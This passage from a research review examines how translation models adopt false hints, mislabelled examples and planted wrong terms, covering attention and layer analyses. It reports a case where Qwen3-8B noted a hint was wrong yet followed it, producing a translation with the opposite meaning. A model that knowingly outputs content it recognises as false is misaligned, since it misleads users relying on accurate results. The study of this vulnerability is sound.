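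Reordered hints helped almost as much as correct ones. The models used the jumbled words but put them in order, clearly correcting the hints' grammar rather than their meaning. Literal hints made little difference on average. Opposite hints reduced every model's fidelity below what it achieved without a hint. The fidelity of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before translating, fell from 1.5 to 0.4.

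GPT-4o-mini also assigned the fidelity scores. It rated each translation 20 times, and Sun and colleagues kept the most frequent rating. A translation scores 3 if it conveys the idiom perfectly, 2 if it does so in part, 1 if it misses the meaning, for instance by being literal, and 0 if it conveys the opposite. The scores correlated well with those of three linguists (0.92 for Finnish, 0.83 for Japanese and 0.78 for French), but the linguists rated only translations made without hints.

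Part of the gap between distorted and opposite hints comes from the scoring scale. Copying "to Kankkula's house" misses the meaning and should score 1, while copying "to good use" reverses it and should score 0, so a model that copied equally often in both conditions would still score lower with opposite hints. Sun and colleagues conclude that harm grows with the distance between the hint and the true meaning, but their fidelity scores cannot separate a greater effect on the model from the heavier penalty for a reversed meaning. Some of the hints meant to be opposite were also not. A program that detects contradictions accepted between 63% of them (for Finnish) and 92% (from English into Persian).

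COMET scores alone would not have revealed the damage. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score rose from 65.3 without hints to 66.4 with opposite hints, while fidelity fell by a third. An idiom is a small part of a sentence, and a fluent English phrase with the wrong meaning may resemble the reference more than an awkward literal one.

### Languages the model knows less well

The adoption rates were higher in languages with less training data. The table gives fidelity for Qwen2.5-7B in three languages, with the adoption rate in brackets.

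| Hint | French | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Correct | 2.5 (67%) | 2.4 (75%) | 2.1 (85%) |
| Literal | 1.5 (58%) | 1.5 (60%) | 1.3 (78%) |
| Distorted | 1.4 (61%) | 1.2 (56%) | 0.8 (80%) |
| Opposite | 0.7 (68%) | 0.9 (64%) | 0.3 (74%) |

Given the distorted hints in Hindi, a real model behaved like the last imaginary one above. It used the hints in 80% of its translations, but its fidelity was 0.8 with or without them because its own attempts at the idioms had been just as poor. The unchanged score alone might suggest that the model had ignored the hints.

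Sun and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the model's weaker knowledge of idioms in such languages. With correct hints, part of the difference also comes from the formula, because a model whose first translation of a French idiom is already correct cannot be counted as adopting the hint. Opposite hints avoid this problem, since the model would rarely write the opposite meaning without a hint. The gap between French and Hindi is 18 points with correct hints and 6 with opposite hints.

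They also describe the reliance on context as more harmful in low-resource languages. Opposite hints lowered fidelity by 0.8 points in French, 0.5 in Hindi and 0.2 in Japanese. The Hindi translations ended up the worst, but the French ones dropped the most because they started higher.

### Attention and confidence

To test whether the model used the hints, Sun and colleagues measured its attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. They summed the weights on the idiom and on the hint as the model wrote its translation. When a hint was present, attention shifted from the idiom to the hint, whether the hint was correct or opposite. The model was therefore processing the false hints, and the match between hint and output was not a coincidence. Attention does not show whether the model evaluated a hint before using it, because the model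 would have to read a hint even to reject it.

They also measured confidence by the entropy of the model's predictions for the words that translate the idiom. For one position in the output, with $p(v)$ as the probability of token $v$, entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and high when many tokens share it, so low entropy means high confidence. With opposite hints, Qwen2.5-7B was more confident than without hints, although its translations were worse. Sun and colleagues call this a failure of self-monitoring.

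A simpler possible cause is that a hint gives the model a phrase to copy. Without a hint, the model can express an idiom in many ways, and its probability is divided among them. With a hint, once the model has begun to copy the phrase, each following word is easy to predict. If so, correct hints should raise confidence too, but the published comparison covers only opposite hints and no hints. Whatever the cause, a user cannot rely on the model's probabilities to reveal a copied error.

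### A contradiction noticed and then followed

In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a hint was wrong. In one published case, the sentence was *J'ai la chair de poule, Andie*, which means "I have goosebumps, Andie", and the hint gave the idiom's meaning as "to feel indifferent". The model wrote that the hint conflicted with the actual meaning but that the user's instruction was to use it, and then translated the sentence as "I feel indifferent, Andie."

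Sun and colleagues describe this as rationalising and suggest, without testing it, that training may have rewarded the model for agreeing with the context rather than for being accurate. The trace supports a simpler explanation, that the model detected the error but followed the instruction anyway. They write that such traces are common but do not count them, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 0.4 came from following the instruction and how much from failing to notice errors.

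A model's written reasoning is also not fully reliable evidence of what produced its translation. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) edited mistakes out of models' reasoning traces. The edits resolved some of the errors but did not reliably improve the translations.

### Larger models and technical terms

In their appendix, Sun and colleagues repeat the idiom test in three languages with Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025. Its fidelity started much higher than that of the Qwen models but still fell by about half with opposite hints.

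| Hint | Hindi | Japanese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Correct | 2.6 (75%) | 2.1 (69%) | 2.7 (51%) |
| Literal | 1.2 (62%) | 1.9 (55%) | 2.1 (31%) |
| Distorted | 1.2 (70%) | 1.9 (61%) | 1.9 (39%) |
| Opposite | 0.8 (88%) | 1.2 (65%) | 1.2 (68%) |

In French, Claude adopted 68% of the opposite hints but only 31% of the literal ones. The model may recognise literal hints as useless more easily because a phrase like "to have the flesh of a hen" does not look like an idiom's meaning, whereas an opposite hint does. In the Japanese column, correct hints oddly scored slightly below no hints and clearly below the same hints with their words reordered (2.4). Differences of a few tenths in this table probably mean little.

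A second check used technical terms instead of idioms, with test sentences from a 2023 shared task and Qwen2.5-7B as the translator. Opposite hints lowered fidelity from 1.5 to 0.7 for Chinese to English, from 2.2 to 1.3 for German to English and from 2.3 to 1.2 for English to Czech. The model adopted 98% of the opposite hints in Czech. The vulnerability is therefore not limited to idioms, and translation prompts include glossaries of technical terms more often than explanations of idioms.

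### Telling the model to ignore a hint

The goosebumps case raises the question of what a model does when told not to use the hint. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, tested this on nine models, including GPT-5.5. They gave 150 common Mandarin nouns false English meanings, such as "apple" for *mǎnóng* (which means "programmer"). The models then translated sentences containing these nouns, and a program checked whether the English used the usual meaning or the false one.

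Overall, 75% of the translations contained only the supplied meaning, 19% contained only the familiar one, and the rest contained both or neither. The translations used the supplied meaning 86% of the time when the sentence suited it, as a sentence about ripeness suits apples, and still did so 64% of the time when the sentence suited the familiar meaning.

In a second experiment, both meanings came from the same category, such as two animals or two occupations, so either would fit the sentence. Adoption rose to 80%. This is the closest test of an error like "tablets" for "drops", which also leaves a sensible sentence.

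Using the meaning supplied in the prompt was not always a mistake. Some prompts presented it as part of a newly documented variety of Mandarin or a language game, so a model that wrote "apple" did what the user asked. Using it was most clearly a mistake when the prompt told the model to rely on its knowledge of Mandarin and ignore any new rule. Even then, 60% of the outputs in the first experiment contained the supplied meaning, and seven of the nine models used it more often than not.

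Reasoning had opposite effects in different models. The table gives the percentage of outputs in the first experiment that contained only the supplied meaning.

| Model and prompts | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, told to ignore the meaning | 29.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5, all prompts | 84.3 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, all prompts | 56.7 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, all prompts | 88.4 | 99.6 |

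With reasoning, GPT-5.5 ignored the meaning when instructed to and adopted it almost every time under the other prompts. The two Qwen models nearly always adopted it, whatever the instruction. Sun and colleagues also found Qwen3-8B easier to mislead in thinking mode, but the GPT-5.5 results show that reasoning does not have this effect on every model. Wu and colleagues caution that the models reason in different ways and with different limits on length.

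Their design also gives better evidence on the role of familiarity, because it varies word frequency within a single language. Models adopted the false meaning for 71% of the most frequent nouns and 79% of the least frequent ones, a modest difference that fits the pattern across languages in the idiom study. Larger models in each family adopted supplied meanings more often than smaller ones, so greater knowledge did not make them more resistant.

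Wu and colleagues first checked how the models translated each noun without any false meaning in the prompt. The familiar translation appeared in only 86% of outputs when the sentence suited the noun and 71% when it did not. An experiment without this baseline would count some of the remaining errors as effects of the prompt. In the cases where a model had given the familiar translation at baseline, it still adopted the false meaning 72% of the time in the first experiment and 78% in the second. The coding cannot separate correcting the false meaning from ignoring it, since both lead to "programmer".

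### Text copied from correct examples

Models also copy from a prompt in a cruder way that doesn't depend on treating its content as correct. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation with Finetuning and In-Context Learning*, Alves, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to translate between English and five European languages. They then compared the models' translations of each sentence with no examples in the prompt and with five. In some cases, adding the examples turned a good translation into unrelated text, even though the examples were ordinary sentence pairs with no planted errors.

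A translation counted as a hallucination if it scored above 30 BLEU without examples and below 3 with them. The table gives the hallucination percentages for models that had seen examples during fine-tuning and those that had not.

| Model | General (FLORES-200) | Medical | Law | Covid-19 information | Customer chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no examples in training | 0.12 | 1.09 | 2.70 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
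| 7B, examples in training | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 13B, no examples in training | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 13B, examples in training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Alves and colleagues read the failed outputs and found that the models often copied text from the prompt, either from the test sentence or from the examples. Other outputs were repetitive, in the wrong language or unrelated to the source. The models that had seen examples during fine-tuning no longer copied from the prompt, though they still hallucinated occasionally. Alves and colleagues do not report what share of the failures were copies.

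Such copying matters for any experiment with planted errors. If the model copies a whole wrong example instead of translating, the error appears in the output, but the model would have copied a correct example too. Only the condition with correct context reveals this. The rate of 2.7% is small compared with the adoption rates for false hints, but it covers only the worst failures. A phrase copied into an otherwise sound translation would not meet the threshold.

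### Revising a supplied draft

Correcting is easiest to observe when it is the task, as in automatic post-editing, where the prompt contains a source sentence and a draft translation that the model has to improve. Unlike an example, the draft is presented as something that may be wrong.

The best models correct wrong translations well. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, had GPT-4o-mini revise English-to-Korean drafts and asked three professional translators to rank the results for 886 segments. Ranks ran from 1 (best) to 5, and the model's revisions averaged 2.39, compared with 2.58 for human editors' revisions and 4.49 for the unrevised drafts. The prompt contained only one example, a Spanish draft that mistranslates the English "cat" as "dog", together with its correction.

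The same study shows that surrounding text can interfere. Another condition added the whole document in both languages to the prompt, with an instruction never to copy from it. This made no significant difference to the ranking for GPT-4o-mini. But Llama 3 8B, which does not officially support Korean, often replaced the draft with other text. In one output, the six-word heading "A final push for female equality" became two sentences about the World Bank, built from material elsewhere in the document. COMET still scored such outputs at about 0.78 out of 1.

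Other models leave most drafts unchanged. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) tested Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, on machine translations from English into Sinhala. The model often returned the drafts unchanged, whatever kind of error they contained, and mostly changed punctuation when it edited them. Copying a draft is correct when the draft is good, so the proportion of copies means little unless we know which drafts needed correcting.

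Models that revise heavily can also make a good draft worse. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) gave six models human drafts in 54 languages and compared the revisions with those of professional editors. On MetricX, an automatic score where lower is better, the drafts averaged 3.02. Gemma 4 31B with reasoning improved this to 2.76, but Qwen3-32B raised it to 3.38 and Olmo 3 32B to 5.07. The comparison favours models that make few changes, because the editors had left more than half of the drafts unchanged, and any change to those drafts moves the text away from the reference.

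The models also tended to accept drafts that followed the English too literally and to rewrite idiomatic ones, whereas human editors tended to rework the literal drafts. Marmonier and colleagues excluded poor translations from this analysis, so it concerns style more than error. It does suggest that models can accept word-for-word translations, and a literally translated idiom is an error of this kind.

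Some developers now train models to revise translations. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a Cohere translation model trained to repair drafts. Each training example paired a machine translation with a revision by a stronger model, and the developers kept a pair only if the revision improved the draft. These pairs give the model clear errors to learn from but no practice in leaving a good draft unchanged.

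When Bouthors and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write its own draft before the final translation, translation quality fell on the subjects it had seen in training. They suggest that the drafts were not accurate enough or that the model could not make good use of them.

### Who appears to have written the mistake

A model may respond differently to an error in its own earlier text than to the same error from someone else. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested this with arithmetic and logic problems. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's reasoning and asked it to check its work. In the other conditions, they repeated the false step character for character but labelled it as a user message, a tool result or an entry in stored memory. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model explicitly identified the step as wrong.

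| Model and task | Only in its own reasoning | Repeated as a user message | Repeated as stored memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0 | 60 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0 | 93 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, arithmetic | 17 | 43 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40 | 90 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53 | 93 | 93 |

Across nine models and three kinds of problem, the most effective label raised the rate significantly in 10 of 12 combinations, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination was tested on only 30 problems, chosen because the model had failed to correct the step before being asked to check. Repetition alone does not explain the effect, because the rate rose by only 7 points when Chen and colleagues repeated the step inside the model's own reasoning.

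The relabelling made the models point out the error more often but changed the accuracy of their final answers little. Before the change, they had often reached the right answer by correcting or ignoring the false step without mentioning it. In translation, a similar effect would matter more to a user who wants a warning about a faulty entry in a translation memory than to one who only needs a good translation.

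The models adopted the outside claim in at most 3.3% of cases when the prompt contained no instruction to trust it. This is far below the adoption rates for false hints in translation, but the two situations differ because a model can recalculate 5 × 16, whereas it either knows an idiom or does not. Adding one sentence that instructed Qwen2.5 72B to treat the stored memory as true without checking raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%. In the Qwen3-8B trace about goosebumps, the stated reason for following the hint is a similar instruction to use it.

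Nobody has repeated the relabelling experiment with translations, but translation prompts also differ in whether the examples appear to come from the user or the model. In a single block of text, the examples are part of the user's message. In a chat layout that presents each example as a separate exchange, such as the one Chitale and colleagues used for Llama 2 7B Chat, the example translations look like the model's own earlier replies. If the arithmetic results carry over to translation, a model would be less likely to point out a wrong example in the chat layout than in the single block.

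## Why models follow false examples

Claude Sonnet 4 translated most French idioms well without help, but its translations were half as faithful when the prompt gave the opposite meaning. Researchers have looked for the cause of such behaviour by changing the answers in the examples and by altering parts of the network while it runs. Most of this work used classification, in which a model chooses a label such as "positive" or "negative" for a text, and only some of it applies to translation.

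### The case that correct answers hardly matter

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues started the debate by giving models examples with random labels. They tested six models, including GPT-3, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. With 16 examples in the prompt, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, and the models usually still did much better than with no examples.

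They concluded that the models had not learned the tasks from how the examples paired texts with labels. On this view, a model has already learned in training to connect a glowing review with the word "positive", and the examples only show it which task to perform.

Changing other parts of the examples showed what they did contribute. Replacing the texts with ones from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. When the prompt listed only texts or only labels instead of pairs, models scored about as low as with no examples, or lower.

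Random labels are often right, however. If each label is drawn uniformly from $c$ options, the expected share of wrong labels is $1 - 1/c$, which is only half in a two-way task. Min and colleagues also tested examples whose labels were all wrong. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, then lost nearly 10 points in classification but still scored higher than it did without examples.

### Evidence that the pairing matters

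Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that an average over many datasets hides large losses on some of them. They fitted a straight line to results from 17 classification datasets:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Here $s$ is the percentage of examples with correct labels and $y$ is the accuracy. In the main set-up, the slope $\beta_1$ was 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. At that slope, random labels in a two-way task would lower accuracy by about 15 points, and entirely wrong labels would lower it by 31. The slope for single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the value for hate speech detection. It was lowest where the models were hardly better than guessing, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much.

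Part of the disagreement comes from how the models chose a label. Many of Min and colleagues' results used the noisy-channel method, which scores each label by the probability of the text given that label. Yoo and colleagues found that the direct method, which scores each label by its probability given the text, is more sensitive to wrong labels. A translation model predicts the target from the source, as in the direct method.

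Accuracy can also miss an effect, because the probability a model gives to the correct label can fall a long way before another label becomes more likely. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured this probability in Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models. Where correct examples helped, random labels almost always lowered it. For Llama 2 70B on film reviews, the average log probability fell by 0.51, equivalent to multiplying a typical probability by 0.6. The effect grew with the number of examples and model size, which helps explain why Min and colleagues saw little of it with 16 examples and mostly smaller models.

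Kossen and colleagues also asked models to identify which of two of the researchers had written a private message, a task that no model could have seen in training. Nearly all the models did better than guessing, so they must have learned from how the examples paired messages with names. The claim that models ignore the pairing is therefore wrong, even for classification.

### Prior knowledge against the examples

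Flipped labels follow a consistent rule, unlike random labels. If a prompt labels every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive", a model can learn the reversal, although it contradicts what the words mean. A model that followed the reversal perfectly would score 0% against the true labels.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per label and flipped the labels on a growing share of them. With all labels flipped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and that of the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, fell to 31%. The original GPT-3 models and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with additional training on instructions, fell only to about the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can override their prior knowledge, and that training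 on instructions makes models keep to it.

Kossen and colleagues dispute this. In their tests, models with 40 to 70 billion parameters learned flipped labels better than chance, but their confidence levelled off below what they reached with normal labels, even when examples filled the whole prompt. The two findings are compatible because accuracy depends only on which label the model ranks as most probable, not on the size of its lead. A model can therefore follow the flipped labels while its prior knowledge still affects the probabilities.

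Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipping test on eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The main evidence for the title's claim that small models "cannot flip their labels" is an override rate of exactly zero. But that rate is always zero, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do. The accuracy figures, which the table gives for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, are more useful.

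| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| News topics | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Duplicate questions | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Average of eight datasets | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

On film reviews, the model's answers matched the flipped labels about half the time, so the examples disrupted its answers without consistently reversing them. On duplicate questions, where the model did badly without examples, even examples with flipped labels raised its accuracy by 31 points, which fits the view that examples are useful for more than their answers.

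*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a more extreme effect when every example has the same label. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters read short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and had to answer "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples were labelled "cat", the models correctly answered "dog" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when one of the eight labels was "dog", but none when all eight were "cat".

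Liu then used five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", as labels. The models gave these words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu infers that a model treats the labels it has seen as a complete list of permitted answers. That description seems right, but the behavior is less clearly a failure, since a person shown eight animals with nonsense names might also conclude that the task was to supply a nonsense name.

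### Losing a correct example and gaining a false one

When a false example takes the place of a correct one, the prompt loses evidence for the right answer and gains evidence for a wrong one. Let $C$ be the score with the correct example, $D$ the score after deleting it and $W$ the score with a false one in its place. The total harm is then

$$C - W = (C - D) + (D - W)$$

Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, compared the effects of mislabelled and missing examples on Jev 1.13, a decision model. Such a model takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Bodner took 1,057 texts, each with three correctly labelled examples in the prompt, and either deleted some of the examples or gave them wrong labels. Wrong labels lowered performance by 13.1 points more than deletion on average, and by 27.6 points more when all three examples were changed.

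It also mattered whether the wrong labels agreed with one another. Giving them all the same wrong label cost 13.2 points more than giving each a different one. Bodner compared the results with a simple formula that adds the model's prior preference for an option to the evidence for it in the examples. Without its fitted constants, the formula is roughly

$$\text{score}(o) = \log p_0(o) + \sum_{i:\, y_i = o} \text{sim}(x, x_i)$$

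Here $p_0(o)$ is the probability of option $o$ with no examples, and the sum adds up the similarity between the test text $x$ and each example $x_i$ labelled $o$. The formula predicted only about half the extra harm from wrong labels that agreed with each other. Jev 1.13 gave repeated false evidence more weight than simple addition would.

Wrong labels also reduced accuracy more if the model had been less confident without examples. When 30% of the stored examples had plausible wrong labels, accuracy fell by 15.5 points on texts where the model's top probability without examples had been 0.5 to 0.8, and by 5.3 points on texts where it had been higher.

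The harm to translation can be split in the same way, because Sun and colleagues tested idioms with correct hints, no hints and opposite hints. The table shows the two parts of the harm in points on a fidelity scale from 0 to 3.

| Model and source language | Loss of the correct hint | Addition of the opposite hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Hindi | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, French | 1.0 | 0.8 |
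| Claude Sonnet 4, Hindi | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, French | 0.3 | 1.2 |

When the model knew few of the idioms, most of the harm came from losing the help of a correct hint, but when it knew most of them, nearly all the harm came from the false hint itself. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a model that scores 0.8 without a hint cannot lose more than 0.8 to a false one. Still, a false hint can greatly lower the score of a model that would do almost as well with no hint as with a correct one.

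### What carries over to translation

Min and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers. They guessed that correct outputs would be unnecessary in open-ended generation too, but noted that a fair test is hard to build because the wrong outputs must resemble the right ones in everything except their pairing with the inputs. Shuffling the translations among a prompt's examples meets this condition. Contrary to their guess, shuffling lowered the translation scores of GPT-3 models, and randomly mismatched pairs took Llama 3.1 8B and TowerInstruct 7B below their zero-shot baselines.

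Translation examples also show the model what kind of text to write, even when the translation is wrong. A single German sentence without its source gave text-davinci-002 half the gain of a full source-translation pair, and a single Russian sentence gave nearly all of it.

Wrong answers in the examples often do less harm in classification than in translation, partly because a random label is right half the time in a two-way task, whereas a random sentence is almost never a translation of the source. Flipped labels also follow a rule the model can learn, while the only pattern in eight mismatched translations is that the output is unrelated to the input. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a capable model might notice that the answers are random and imitate the randomness, which is one possible explanation for XGLM's score of zero with mismatched pairs.

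In translation, the closest equivalent of a flipped label is a word that the prompt consistently mistranslates. Wu and colleagues tested this with false meanings for Mandarin nouns. Models usually adopted the false meaning, and larger models in a family did so more often than smaller ones. These results resemble those of Wei and colleagues.

The premise that answers come from a short list fits translation worst. No prompt can list all the possible translations of a sentence, so Liu's finding cannot apply to whole sentences. Repetition has also done much less harm in translation. Eight copies of one correct pair lowered XGLM's German-to-English score by only 2 points. But those copies repeated the source along with the target, so they were not evidence that every source has the same translation. A closer test would pair eight different German sentences with the same English one.

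Translating a single word can be close to classification. In a medicine leaflet, only a few words are plausible after "Take the", such as "drops", "tablets" and "capsules". If every example in the prompt mentions tablets, the prompt resembles Liu's eight "cat" labels. The classification results are therefore a better guide to the effect of wrong terms than to the effect of mismatched sentences.

Min and colleagues also assume that the model already knows the task. This is reasonable for German and English, but much less so for Efik or Ladin, where the examples may be the model's main source of vocabulary. They acknowledge that examples may not help if the model has not learned in training how the task pairs inputs with outputs. Later studies of languages like Efik and Ladin found large gains from examples, so the models must learn some of this pairing from the prompt, and could learn a false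 pairing in the same way.

### Heads that continue a pattern

Inside the network, one likely route for a false word is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) states its rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]: if B followed A earlier in the text, expect B after A again. With the tablets example in the prompt, it might work like this:

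1. As the model reads "Take the tablets after meals", an early head stores at "tablets" the information that the preceding word was "the".
2. Later, the output has reached "Take the". An induction head at this "the" searches the prompt for a position that records the same preceding word.
3. It finds "tablets" and raises the probability that "tablets" comes next.

This is a simplification, because "the" occurs often and the heads in large models match approximately. Other parts of the network also process *Tropfen* in the test sentence and make "drops" more likely. The rule does not depend on whether the earlier text was a correct translation.

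To test how much models rely on these heads when learning from examples, the researchers removed the 1% or 3% of heads that matched patterns most strongly. They also tried keeping the heads but blocking only their pattern-matching attention, which lowered performance with examples at least as much as removing them. The heads therefore matter for learning from good examples as well as bad ones.

Translation needs more than literal copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a single anecdotal example, a "translation head" in a model with 13 billion parameters. This head scored 0.85 for finding the matching place in the text but 0.20 for copying the word there. A literal copying head scored 0.75 and 0.89 on the same measures.

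In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified two kinds of attention head by moving the output of single heads between prompts. Token heads copy the next token exactly. Concept heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and carry over its meaning as a unit.

They then replaced the outputs of these heads with averages from unrelated text while the model completed word lists. Each prompt listed ten words and then their counterparts in the same order, such as the English translations. In Llama 2 7B, disabling the concept heads damaged translation but left exact copying intact. With the token heads disabled, the model could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. When asked to copy a sentence in this state, it produced a paraphrase.

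A wrong translation could therefore spread by either route. Token heads would copy its words, and a search for shared text can detect this. Concept heads would copy only its meaning, which Feucht and colleagues argue is largely independent of language. If so, an error in a pivot could reach the output without any shared spelling. The word lists contained no errors, though, so the experiment shows that both routes exist but not which one carries a false example.

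### Layers where false labels take over

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate what it would answer if it stopped partway. The method, known as the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to an intermediate state:

$$p_{\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_{\ell})\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the model's internal state after layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last state into a score for every token.

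Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, applied this method to classification with wrong labels that followed a consistent rule, such as flipped labels. They first checked that the models were copying the errors rather than becoming confused. In tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the wrong label that the examples implied, and did so twice as often after 40 examples as at the start.

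In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples. The two accuracies then diverged sharply, between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on nearly every dataset, and accuracy with wrong examples kept falling. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking, because stopping at an earlier layer would have given better results. They then removed parts of GPT-J after layer 16. The table gives the model's average accuracy on 14 datasets.

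| Removed after layer 16 | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Attention heads | 64.5% | 47.6% |
| Feed-forward parts | 65.8% | 38.0% |
| Whole layers | 64.0% | 47.7% |

The late attention heads caused nearly all the harm done after layer 16. But removing the late layers only narrowed the gap between correct and wrong labels from 28 points to 16, so more than half of the harm remained. The gain was much smaller in the two other models with reported figures, at 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX.

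Halawi and colleagues then looked for "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the test text and make the model more likely to output those labels. Removing five of them, about 1% of all heads, closed 38.9% of the gap on average and barely affected accuracy with correct examples.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found a related process in addition problems whose answers were always one too high. The model first computed the correct sum, then added one, a step it had inferred from the examples. The study identified two more groups of heads that help models process false examples, so the false induction heads are probably only part of the mechanism.

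Liu reports the same sequence in Llama 3.2 1B when all the example labels were identical. The logit lens gave the correct answer almost every time at layers 9 to 11, but never by layer 14. This suggests that the model computed the correct answer and then overrode it. However, all the scored items described dogs, so a layer that favoured the word "dog" would also have scored well. Even with balanced labels, accuracy fell to 49% in the later layers.

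Replacing activations gives firmer evidence. In Pythia-1B, Liu took the attention outputs of three layers from a prompt with correct labels and inserted them into the run with identical labels. This was enough to undo almost all of the effect, raising the average probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 for the correct labels. Switching off the individual heads that seemed most responsible did not undo the effect, which suggests that several heads contribute to it.

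All these layer results concern the choice of one label. A translation has many tokens and many acceptable wordings, so a researcher would have to repeat the layer analysis at each word and decide which alternatives count as correct. The most promising starting point would be the single word where the model chooses between a planted error and the right translation.

### Heads and neurons in translation

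Researchers who intervened on models during translation itself have found where the models process examples, but have not traced a false word from an example to the output. In *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) located the relevant attention heads in Llama 2 7B using ten examples with shuffled translations. They tested each head by replacing its output, as Lasnier and colleagues later did in newer models. Here too, only a few of the 1,024 heads stood out.

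Wang and colleagues then selected the heads that mattered in all four translation directions they had tested, and added the average output of those heads to the model while it translated without examples. From English into German, this cut the share of outputs in the wrong language by 86% and raised BLEU by 77%, compared with 101% for five actual examples. The added signal contained no example text, yet it produced about three quarters of the gain from five examples, mainly because it indicated which language to write in. However, the same method lowered BLEU by 14% from Chinese into English.

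Models seem to compress some of what they learn from examples into a general instruction, such as to translate into German, while particular words from the examples affect the output through a separate mechanism. A wrong example could interfere with either, but the experiment tested only the general instruction.

The neurons that Wang and colleagues linked to repetition concern a different fault, in which the model writes the same phrase over and over until the output ends. To find them, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability $f$ of repeating a phrase:

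$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial f(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w} \, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activity, and the integral adds up its influence as the activity rises from zero to that level. They excluded neurons that were equally important the first time the phrase appeared. Switching off the few that remained in all four translation directions reduced repetitive outputs by 19% to 39% and changed BLEU by less than 1%. Before this, only 0.2% to 1.5% of translations with one example were repetitive. The neurons may help explain the loops that appeared in some very long prompts, but no evidence links them to copying an error from an example.

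Attribution studies measure how much each part of the prompt contributes to the output. Zaranis and colleagues found that the source sides of examples contribute heavily. This does not mean that the model copies them, since it can use a source sentence to decide which example is relevant and then take the wording from that example's translation. Similarly, a model's attention to a false hint does not mean that the model copies the hint.

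### Noisy translations in training data

Models also learn false patterns during fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on only 32 or 1,024 sentence pairs. In some of the sets, they replaced one side of each pair with a machine translation, made either sentence by sentence or word by word. They did this with German, in which the model was fairly capable, and with Hausa, in which it had almost no ability, and tested the fine-tuned models in 11 translation directions.

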